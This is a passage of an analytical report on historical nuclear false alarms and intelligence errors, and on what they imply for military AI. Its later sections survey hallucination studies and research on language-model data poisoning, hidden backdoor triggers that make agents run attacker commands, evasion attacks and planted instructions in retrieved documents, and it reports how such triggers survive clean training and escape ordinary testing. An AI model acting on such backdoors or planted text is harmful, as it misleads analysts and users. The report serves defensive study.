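On 3 and 6 June 1980, displays showed incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing and that differed between headquarters. Bomber crews started their engines. Engineers traced the fault to a chip worth less than a dollar in a communications computer. The computer tested its lines by continually sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Staff soon doubted the warnings because the numbers made no sense and the sensors detected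 no missiles. Errors by a language model are harder to spot because a wrong assessment can be written as fluently as a correct one.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more, apparently because sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled the heat of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged the alarm false. He later explained that an American first strike was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

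The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* says Petrov breached protocol by not informing his superiors. In his own later accounts, he said he did report the alarm, but as false. His version makes him less of a lone barrier against war, because other officers would have received the warning and the radars still had to confirm it. If an attack were confirmed, Soviet leaders might have had no more than ten minutes to choose a response. That estimate comes from the most comprehensive official study of the period, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed intelligence for the US president.

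Petrov's case, of the three, most resembles a failure of modern image recognition, in which harmless conditions produce the pattern a system was built to find. He could see that one kind of sensor had reported launches and that radar had not confirmed them. If software had merged the data from both into a single assessment with a confidence score, the missing radar confirmation might have been harder to notice.

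### RYaN and the search for signs of an attack

In May 1981, Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers that the new American administration was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. The KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, made finding evidence of such a plan their top priority. The effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB's East German partners worked with it on RYaN until 1989, according to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer.

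RYaN was also the name of a computer model. The Board reported that the KGB had developed it in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It contained 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen from the factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The model fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, preferred 70 and regarded 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

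That figure may have been roughly right, since the Soviet economy was falling behind, but the KGB misinterpreted it. Its analysts assumed that the United States might be inclined to attack if it had decisive superiority, so they treated every sign of Soviet economic weakness as a sign of danger. More accurate data could not have corrected this mistake, because the model measured relative strength and its users inferred American intentions from the result.

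The Board thought a numerical model would have appealed to Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. The model's results reportedly went to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, once a month. But the Board could not establish how much they influenced the Politburo's thinking, and found no evidence that anyone had tied the model to military plans. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) quotes East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Markus Wolf, warning that Soviet plans for computer applications might never be put into practice.

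The human side of RYaN is better documented and closer to the indirect pathway. KGB officers abroad had to watch for signs of war preparations, from military alerts to movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings. From February 1983, KGB offices in NATO countries had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing new. The political officers working on RYaN in London did not believe an attack was imminent, but they sent alarming material because Moscow wanted it. Two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken and that their own reports might be partly to blame.

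In March 1984, the KGB's London office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". The office gave no specific source, as was usual in KGB field reports. A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The office also reported a local blood donor campaign, because blood drives were on the list of indicators, and headquarters praised that report in particular. The Board described a cycle in which frightened leaders demanded more reports and the reports increased their fear.

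American intelligence may have unintentionally made this worse. The FBI told the Board that, in some double-agent operations, US agencies had given Soviet services material that could be read as showing an intention to strike first, presumably to make the agents credible. The Soviet services were therefore getting some of their evidence from people the United States controlled.

Another error was in a single data entry, the range of the Pershing II missiles that NATO began deploying in West Germany in late 1983. Their range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from there, but Warsaw Pact sources listed it as 2,500 kilometres. With the longer range, the missiles could have hit Soviet command posts around Moscow, and by Soviet calculations they probably cut the warning of an American first strike to about eight minutes. That was less warning than the Soviet Union had before it spent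 years improving its radars and satellites.

RYaN added to a fear of attack that Soviet leaders already had. A 1988 US intelligence estimate, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board quoted, traced the collection effort to high-level political concern and considered it only possible that the model's results had added to the urgency. Soviet forces were also vulnerable for reasons unrelated to false data. Their bombers needed hours or days to get ready for war, and most of their missile submarines were in port. From 1980, the navy cut the launch times of its submarines on duty from four hours to, eventually, twenty minutes. In January 1983, the armed forces added a new alert condition for a surprise attack already in progress.

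The mistaken belief in a coming attack lasted nearly four years. It faded gradually as no attack came, the indicators yielded nothing concrete, and some of the most suspicious leaders died or lost their posts. When the acting head of the London office raised RYaN with a senior friend in Moscow in January 1985, the friend brushed him off with an expletive.

Unlike a modern neural network, the KGB's model used weights that people had chosen, so an expert could in principle have inspected each one, though few people could have made sense of all 40,000. Modern AI would also change how the indicators are collected. KGB officers in London were sceptical of RYaN and often sent their fortnightly reports only after Moscow reminded them, which slowed the programme a little. Software that scanned the news for the same indicators would report on time without needing a sceptical officer.

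### The dispute over Able Archer

Able Archer 83 was a NATO command exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (Miles, 2021) recounts its fictional war, which began between Soviet and American proxies in Yemen and spread until the Soviet Union had taken Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway. Even the exercise's dates have been disputed. *War Scare* (2017), a letter in the journal *Survival*, uses an American after-action report to correct an article that dated the exercise to 2 to 11 November. The Board gave 7 to 11 November.

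NATO held the exercise every year, but the 1983 version had new features. Staff tested new release procedures and sent messages that moved imaginary forces through successive stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. Soviet planners had reason to be disturbed, because in their own exercises, NATO always launched a surprise attack from a large training manoeuvre.

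The Board found that Soviet forces had reacted to the exercise on an unparalleled scale. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and moved nuclear weapons by helicopter from storage to delivery units. They suspended all other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Some units went to thirty minutes' readiness around the clock. The alert apparently ended with the exercise on 11 November.

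Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units in East Germany had raised their readiness, but he advised against raising American readiness in response. The Board concluded that he and his colleagues had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance", since nobody had told them that Soviet thinking might have changed.

A second report, about Soviet air units in Poland preparing nuclear weapons, reached Perroots only in December. He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised in November if he had known what he learned later. Armed forces want AI partly so that reports like these reach commanders quickly and together. In this case, full and accurate information might have led to an American alert, which Soviet observers could have taken as proof that the exercise was a cover for an attack.

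American analysts then made the opposite mistake to the KGB's. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 expressed strong confidence that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence could not support such confidence, and accused the analysts of explaining away facts that did not fit. It recommended that analysts set out several explanations, each with a rough probability and an assessment of the danger if American leaders wrongly rejected it. By 1988 the intelligence agencies had accepted the reports on RYaN, but they put the new judgement in a closely guarded annex on Soviet spying. A more widely read estimate that December repeated the old doubts.

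How close the exercise brought the world to war remains in dispute. Jones and colleagues, of the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtains and publishes secret documents, regard the Board's report as the strongest evidence that the danger was real. They stress that the Board had access to all US intelligence files and conducted more than 75 interviews. A historical study by the CIA (1997) also judged that those who saw the Soviet fears as genuine were closer to the truth than those who called them propaganda. But a CIA analysis from December 1983, published by the National Security Archive, concluded that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and did not expect a military confrontation soon.

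In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) rejects the near-war account altogether. He argues that RYaN was "nowhere near operational" during Able Archer and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly. He uses the Eastern bloc's political, military and intelligence archives, whereas the Board relied mainly on what Western agencies had collected.

Some of this conflict may arise because the name RYaN was used for both a computer model, which the KGB could have had working in 1979, and a system for tracking indicators, which was still unfinished in 1983. The chronology supports Miles on one point, since the London reports that the Board described in most detail, about the blood donors and the cruise missiles, date from the spring of 1984 and cannot have caused an alert in November 1983. But his argument about RYaN does not disprove the alert itself, for which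 the Board had separate evidence.

The Board was also more cautious than some of its readers. It had little doubt that the Soviets were worried but found it hard to judge how worried they were, and it noted that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. There is good evidence that Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of an attack and that some air units went on an unusual alert, but much weaker evidence that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a strike. The Soviet response to Able Archer is therefore best read as a probable mistaken alert.

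### Errors outside nuclear systems

The case of the Iraqi defector known as Curveball shows that many intelligence reports can rest on a single source. He told German intelligence that he had helped build mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans did not let American officers question him, but they passed on his claims. The US Defense Intelligence Agency then circulated almost 100 reports based on them. In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate stated that Iraq had such laboratories. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. Inspectors found no laboratories, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied.

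A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the judgement about mobile laboratories had rested almost entirely on this one source. It also found that repetition in the daily briefings for senior officials gave the impression of many corroborating reports when there were few sources. This was common-source error on a large scale. Some of the supposed corroboration came from a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled a fabricator in May 2002. The agency failed to withdraw his original report, so analysts went on using it. As with the American estimates of the Soviet war scare, the correction did not reach the people repeating the claim.

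Some intelligence officers in Germany and the United States doubted Curveball before the war, but the error survived because his claims were passed on without those doubts. No software fabricated anything in this case, but a language model summarising those 100 reports could easily have treated them as 100 sources in agreement.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews with a minute or less to question the system's classifications shot down two friendly aircraft that it had misclassified as missiles. Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks flying objects and classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. On 23 March, one battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile attacking its radar. The aircraft's identification signal did not register, and the crew fired, killing both airmen. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed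 its pilot after the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later found that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights for every hostile missile, even a low misclassification rate was likely to get someone killed. The same problem applies to AI that looks for missile launchers among thousands of ordinary trucks.

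Patriot's classifier followed rules that engineers had written, which helped investigators work out why it failed. A model that learns its own rules from data is harder to examine afterwards. The two errors did not escalate beyond the loss of the aircraft because British and American commanders were allies and could quickly establish what had happened. If a Patriot had shot down a Russian aircraft in a crisis, Moscow would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

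In March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistan tracked the missile but did not retaliate. India publicly acknowledged the launch two days later and at first blamed a technical malfunction. It later dismissed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. The accident involved a conventional weapon, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part. Restraint was easier because the two countries were not in a crisis and the missile damaged property but killed nobody.

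### What averted disasters can show

There are too few of these cases to estimate a failure rate. The nuclear alarms all date from 1979 to 1983 and come from two countries, chiefly because American and Soviet records have become public and most others have not. Even the American record is incomplete. The National Security Archive first requested the Board's report in 2004 and received it in 2015, with many passages on the Soviet alert still censored. Historians are also more likely to study dramatic alarms than ones that were quickly dismissed.

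A more basic problem is that historians can study only averted disasters. If an alarm had led to a full nuclear exchange, there might be no archives and few historians left. Any record that survives will therefore show that every alarm ended without one, whether the danger was large or small.

The safe outcomes of the 1979, 1980 and September 1983 alarms and the Able Archer exercise are weak evidence that the risk of nuclear war was low. If each event had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war in all four would be 96%. If each had a 10% chance, it would still be 66%. The roughly 1,500 false alarms that NORAD and other commands handled between 1979 and 1982 are a larger sample. But even if they were all alike and independent, they would rule out only a risk above about 1 in 500 per alarm, with 95% confidence. None of these alarms happened during a crisis as severe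 as the one over Cuba in 1962, so they provide little evidence of how the same staff would have performed in one.

The 1979 and 1980 alarms give reasonable grounds for confidence. Officers followed procedures, checked sensors that the fault had not affected and reached the right answer, and others could have done the same. Perroots's decision is less reassuring, because it depended on his temperament and on a report that arrived late. Petrov's falls somewhere between the two, since he used his judgement but also knew that the radars had not detected any missiles.

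Curveball and the Patriot shootings avoid this survivorship bias because people lived to investigate them. They are still not a fair sample, since correct intelligence reports and aircraft identifications don't lead to inquiries. But they do show people failing to stop an error when the apparent confirmation came from the same source as the original claim, or when nobody had time to look for confirmation.

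## Experiments on how AI models fail and how their data can be corrupted

Investigators traced the 1979 false alarm to an exercise scenario and the 1980 false alarms to a faulty chip, but they had only a few events to study. With an AI model, researchers can cause thousands of failures and count them. Their experiments show which conditions make errors more common and how little an attacker may need to change to cause an error. They do not give an error rate for any military system, because they mostly use public or synthetic data.

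### Errors without an attacker

An image-recognition model may fail on conditions or objects missing from its training data, such as snow, an unusual camera angle or a vehicle that entered service after training. Strategic warning is an extreme case because no nuclear-armed state has carried out a nuclear attack on another. Developers therefore have no real examples of the preparations for one and have to rely on exercises, simulations and expert opinion, much as the KGB relied on experts' views of the Second World War when it built RYaN's computer model.

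Language models have similar trouble with obscure facts. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested this with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, many of them on subjects that rarely appear in training data. A second model generated follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims, and outside programming an automated judge checked the claims against the content of those sources. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search.

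Some of these errors would be easy to miss. In one case, a model cited a real paper about a question-answering test but wrote that the test covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper required questions whose answers do not change over time. A supervisor who checked only that the source existed would have approved the claim. Hallucinations also became more common later in a conversation, because models built on their own earlier mistakes.

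The 30% figure comes from a test that Fan and colleagues made hard on purpose, and companies have since replaced the models tested, so it is not a general error rate. On an easier test of long answers about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 family hallucinated only about 1% of the time, even without search. The automated judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human reviewers on about 88% of its decisions about content, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5%.

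Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a test closer to summarising intelligence reports. A program generated documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers were known in advance. Some questions were about people or things that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer to them had to be a fabrication.

The test covered 35 models that anyone can download. When the documents came to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), the best model fabricated answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other strong models to 5–7%. Fabrication nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could handle that much text fabricated answers more than 10% of the time. An intelligence agency would most want a summarising tool when it had too much to read, but the models in this test fabricated most often when given the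 most text.

Overall accuracy was a poor guide to fabrication. In the shortest test, a model from the GLM family answered about 92% of all questions correctly and one from the Qwen family about 89%, but the Qwen model fabricated answers about four times as often (23% against 6%). An agency that compared only their accuracy could miss this more important difference. The test included none of the leading closed models, so the exact rates may not apply to what an intelligence agency would buy. Roig also works for a company that sells AI systems to businesses.

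Newer models do not always hallucinate less. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeated an earlier test of how often models name software packages that do not exist. Five recent models invented packages in 3.63% to 5.02% of mentions, compared with 3.59% for the best model in the earlier test, from 2024. Naming software is very different from analysing documents, and some of the five were smaller, cheaper models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the next version will fix the problem.

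Errors would matter less if models reliably indicated when they were unsure. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely are true. Roig's questions about nonexistent things test a basic part of calibration, whether a model declines to answer when it has no information. Even a well-calibrated system can become overconfident when conditions change. Suppose an image-recognition model gives 1,000 detections a score of 90%, and 900 of them are correct. If an adversary adds 300 decoys that also score 90%, only 900 of the 1,300 detections, or 69%, are correct, but the analyst still sees a score of 90%.

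### How an attacker can corrupt the output

An attacker can interfere before, during or after a model's training. Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns or retrieves information. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model so that the model misreads it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a guide from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, sorts attacks on training data by purpose. Some make a model worse at everything, which users are likely to notice. Others cause particular errors and leave the rest of the model's work intact. The most elaborate attacks plant a hidden trigger, or backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a certain word, symbol or pattern appears in its input.

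A poisoned model can pass its tests because the errors affect few cases. The primer describes attacks on a single subgroup of the data that leave average accuracy almost unchanged. For example, if one type of launcher makes up 0.5% of the test images, a model that misclassifies all of them loses only half a percentage point of accuracy.

The primer's military examples, such as a satellite-image tool that labels any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly, are hypothetical. The primer calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" but also says that attacks on the training of language models remain largely theoretical for models in use. Both statements can be true because poisoning models in experiments, which researchers have done repeatedly, is different from catching an adversary poisoning a deployed model.

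### The October 2025 poisoning study

Before 2025, researchers usually assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of its training data, such as the 0.1% used in one 2024 experiment. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

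The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They trained each size on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text. This made 24 combinations, and they trained 72 models in total because they repeated each combination three times to allow for chance.

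The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity (how improbable the text is) of the results. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, increasing perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the training text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

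The researchers also took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%. In another test, they poisoned fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so that a trigger would make the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

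The gibberish attack was harmless, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In a military setting, it would be more like a breakdown than a deception, since an analyst would see at once that something was wrong. Anthropic wrote in its summary of the study that it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into software. The researchers also did not test whether the gibberish trigger would still work after the further training that companies give a model before release.

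The study does not imply that all damage depends on the number of poisoned documents. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied how corrupted data make a model worse in general, without any trigger. They found that the damage grows with the corrupted share of the data, roughly as

Δ ≈ C · ε^a,

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, ε is the corrupted share, and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They proved that, under standard smoothness assumptions, a should equal 2. Removing 90% of the corrupted data would then reduce the damage a hundredfold. But their trained models had fractional exponents, which those assumptions cannot produce.

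To explain this, they solved a simplified statistical model in which much of the useful information comes from rare examples. Its parameter q is smaller when extreme examples are more common. The exponent is q/(q + 2) when the number of features the model must learn grows in proportion to the data, and 2 − 2/q when data are far more plentiful. If q is 3, the exponents are 0.6 and 1.33. With an exponent of 0.6, removing 90% of the corrupted data would still leave about a quarter of the damage. If real models behave similarly, partially cleaning a military dataset could help much less than its managers expect.

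### Whether poison survives later training

Companies train a language model further on selected examples before releasing it, which could remove whatever an attacker planted. Two 2026 studies tested this and got different results.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The text made plausible claims, so it is closer than gibberish to what intelligence work deals with. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the planted text clearly shifted the models' preferences. After further training on clean conversations, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, but one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.

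Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained agents that carry out tasks on a computer, and planted a trigger that made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the initial training data, and all later training was clean. In one version, the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion.

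The 92.7% figure counts requests for which the attack succeeded at least once in 32 tries, so it overstates how often a single try works. It implies an average success rate of at least 8% per try, though the true rate could be much higher. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker had to insert into the text the agent read, succeeded at least once in 32 tries for only 10.5% of requests.

The researchers also used much more poisoned data than Souly and colleagues did in their October 2025 study, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000 in 250 documents. But the largest model still ran the command in some cases when the researchers cut the poisoned data to 0.0005% of the training data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in the October 2025 study.

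| Study | Largest model | Planted behaviour | Effect of clean training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Gibberish after a trigger | Not tested for gibberish; a similar language-switching trigger slowly weakened |
| Graf and colleagues | 1.3 billion | Preference for one company over another | Removed more of the effect in larger models |
| Hu and colleagues | 4 billion | Running an attacker's command after a trigger | Left a stronger effect in larger models |

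The trends may differ because the types of behaviour differ. Training on clean conversations can gradually change a general preference, but those conversations rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken the behaviour that follows it. If this is right, ordinary training offers some protection against planted opinions and much less against hidden triggers. It is uncertain whether either trend holds for leading commercial models, because they are far larger than any of these and go through much more training before release.

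### Evasion attacks on image recognition

Researchers showed by 2014 that changing an image too slightly for a person to notice could make an image-recognition model mislabel it. Halder and colleagues recount one later explanation, that models rely on features that predict the correct label in the training images but mean nothing to people. According to a 2026 proposal, the range of images a network confidently assigns to a category can be much wider than the range a person would accept. If so, a model would confidently label as "launcher" many images that look nothing like a launcher, and an attacker would need to find only one of them.

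An attacker could use this to hide a real launcher or to make a harmless vehicle look like one. Saltini gives the example of altering drone imagery to disguise a mobile missile launcher. Missing a real launcher would falsely reassure a government, but mistaking a harmless vehicle for one would be more likely to cause a false alert that could start a nuclear crisis.

An attacker can alter either the image file or the scene. Altering the file requires access to the system somewhere between the sensor and the model, but a state can alter scenes on its own territory without that access. However, a pattern that fools a model from one angle may fail from another, or under cloud, and the attacker usually cannot see what label the model produced. Saltini notes that attackers can sometimes infer protected information about a model or its training data, which would help them find further weaknesses.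 A second sensor of a different kind makes the attack harder, since paint that causes a model to misclassify a photograph would not normally change a radar image.

The evidence for attacks on overhead imagery is weaker than the evidence for poisoned language models. Saltini's launcher example and the painted ships in Hershkovitz's primer illustrate how such an attack could work, but neither includes a measured success rate. An agency would have to test its own model on images from its own sensors to get one.

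### False documents and planted instructions

Many language models search a collection of documents before they answer. An attacker who can add a document to that collection can manipulate the answers without interfering with training. The document can contain a false claim that the model repeats, or an instruction that the model follows as if the user had written it. It can affect answers as soon as the model retrieves it, whereas poisoned training data has to be in place months or years earlier.

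Better models may still pass on false claims. Roig's test scored models on whether their answers matched the documents, so a model that accurately repeated a forged report would get full marks. Reducing hallucination therefore makes a system more reliable when its sources are sound, but also makes it repeat forgeries more accurately. The model would need some way to judge whether a source deserves trust, such as checking its provenance or looking for independent reports that contradict it.

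In Fan and colleagues' test, web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate, but it also makes the model's answers depend on whatever is on the web that day. Hershkovitz cites a Russian-linked network of websites whose material has reached some language editions of Wikipedia, where models can find it. Analysts also read Wikipedia, and if one checks a model's claim against a page the model has already used, their agreement is a common-source error because both rely on the same page.

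The agent encountered Hu and colleagues' weaker trigger in material such as a log or a chat message that came with a harmless task. The trigger worked only on models that the attacker had already poisoned, so the 10.5% result is little evidence of how well planted instructions work alone. It shows that an attacker can combine poisoning with planted text, by poisoning a model early and activating it later with a document. Anthropic describes a simpler combination, in which someone puts a trigger on a website so that a poisoned model produces gibberish whenever it retrieves the page.

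### Technical defences

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) sorts defences against poisoned training data by when they act. Before training, developers can remove suspicious examples. During training, they can give more weight to reliable examples or limit the influence of doubtful ones. After training, they can search the model for hidden triggers, screen its inputs or retrain it. Methods used during or after training require access to the model's internals, and those used after training also need a small set of data known to be clean. An armed force that rents a closed commercial model has neither the training data nor access to the internals, so it has to rely on the company for these defences.

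Graf and colleagues measured how much planted text gets past ordinary filters. They simulated adding text to the comment sections of web pages, without posting anything on real sites. About 3.4% of the pages in their sample had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality pages. Together, these rates mean that planted comments would get through on 0.13% of all pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training collection. To get 250 poisoned documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. None of the planted advertisements worked, because the extracted text did not include them.

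The filters removed most of the planted comments, but mainly because they discarded poor pages of every kind, whether or not they were poisoned. Pages with genuine comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. It works least well on false claims because a fluent one looks like any other claim, and these are the material most likely to mislead an intelligence analyst.

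Further training on clean data has had mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened their language-switching trigger, but the triggers in Hu and colleagues' larger models survived a full sequence of clean training. Ordinary testing was unlikely to reveal the triggers. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model, and they produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent.

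Hershkovitz judges detection and defence weak relative to the size of the problem. Audits of finished models are expensive and can miss small distortions, and methods for making a model forget what it has learned are still immature. Anthropic is more optimistic and considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender examines the data and the model. A company that keeps its training data and has time to search it does have this advantage, but it is much smaller for a customer who receives only the finished model, or for a company that does not know what to look for.

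Saltini adds that making a model more robust often reduces its performance, and that fixing one weakness can worsen another. A filter strict enough to block most planted documents would probably also block some genuine warnings, which are rare and may come from unfamiliar sources.

### From the laboratory to classified networks

Intelligence agencies and armed forces keep their most sensitive systems behind air gaps. An air gap would block the attack in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because the agent had to download a program from the attacker's website. But it would not stop a poisoned model from putting a false sentence in a briefing.

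Isolating a network also doesn't protect a model that someone poisoned before it was installed there. Commercial language models learn from public text, including pages that anyone can edit, so an attacker could influence a model without entering the classified network where the company may later install a copy. Agencies that download and adapt a free model face a similar risk, because it can contain a hidden trigger. Hershkovitz also lists contractors who label images, companies that train models for others, and insiders as possible routes for poisoning.

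Attackers gain further access through open sources, which intelligence agencies have good reason to use. Commercial satellite images, news reports and social media can reveal a military movement before a secret source does. An agency may copy this material onto its classified network every day, and any document an attacker has planted in it can be copied too.

Getting a document into a model's training data is much easier than causing a particular error in a particular crisis. An attacker would have to guess which model an agency would choose, how the agency would adapt it and what analysts would ask, and could not test the result on the real system. Saltini warns that attacks on AI need relatively few resources and could be within reach of non-state groups. This is plausible for crude disruption or for placing false stories online, but a hidden trigger that makes a model misreport one country's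 missile forces would probably require a state, or an insider who knew the system.

Attackers face fewer obstacles when they forge documents for a model to retrieve or alter the scenes it analyzes. They can act during the crisis, when they know what the other side is looking for, and they don't need to know which model it uses if the false evidence would also convince a person. Older methods of deception can therefore work on AI systems too, and these systems may spread the false conclusions faster. In a near-term nuclear crisis, a forged report in an agency's document collection is a more likely danger than a trigger planted years earlier, although experiments on triggers have produced more striking numbers.

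An agency that found a wrong output would have trouble telling whether someone had caused it deliberately. Suppose a model makes accidental errors in 5% of 10,000 summaries, and an adversary corrupts five others. Investigators would have 505 wrong summaries, only five of them corrupted by the adversary. Both kinds might contain the same errors, such as a wrong date or a missing caveat. Lower hallucination rates would make corrupted outputs easier to find, because investigators would have fewer accidental errors to rule out.

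Repeating the question may not reveal tampering either. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so an error that disappears on the second try looks like an ordinary hallucination. Errors caused by Hu and colleagues' rarer trigger would have looked the same. For about nine in ten requests containing that trigger, the poisoned model behaved normally in all 32 tries. An investigator with the right model and the exact request could repeat the request 32 times and still wrongly conclude that nobody had tampered with the model.

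## Experiments and war games on decisions made with flawed information

A false output from a model becomes dangerous when someone believes and acts on it. Researchers have studied parts of that process by giving people wrong advice during a short task, asking experts how they would respond to an attack, and having language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states. The tests of wrong advice give the clearest measurements, but identifying an aircraft as friendly or enemy is very different from deciding whether to use nuclear weapons.

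### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it among about 9,000 adults in Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. *International Studies Quarterly* published the study in 2024.

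Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's armed forces or to an enemy. They practised on five pictures, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then saw ten more pictures for 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI algorithm then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

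Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the recommendation came from an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with intermediate levels, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

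These figures measure reliance rather than automation bias, because they combine cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so a changed answer could be a correction or a mistake. Many participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. The fall at the top of the scale is less certain than the rest of the curve because few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of 9,016 answered both of the study's factual questions about it correctly.

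In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) analyzed responses to wrong and correct advice separately. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough of the aircraft for participants to check the advice.

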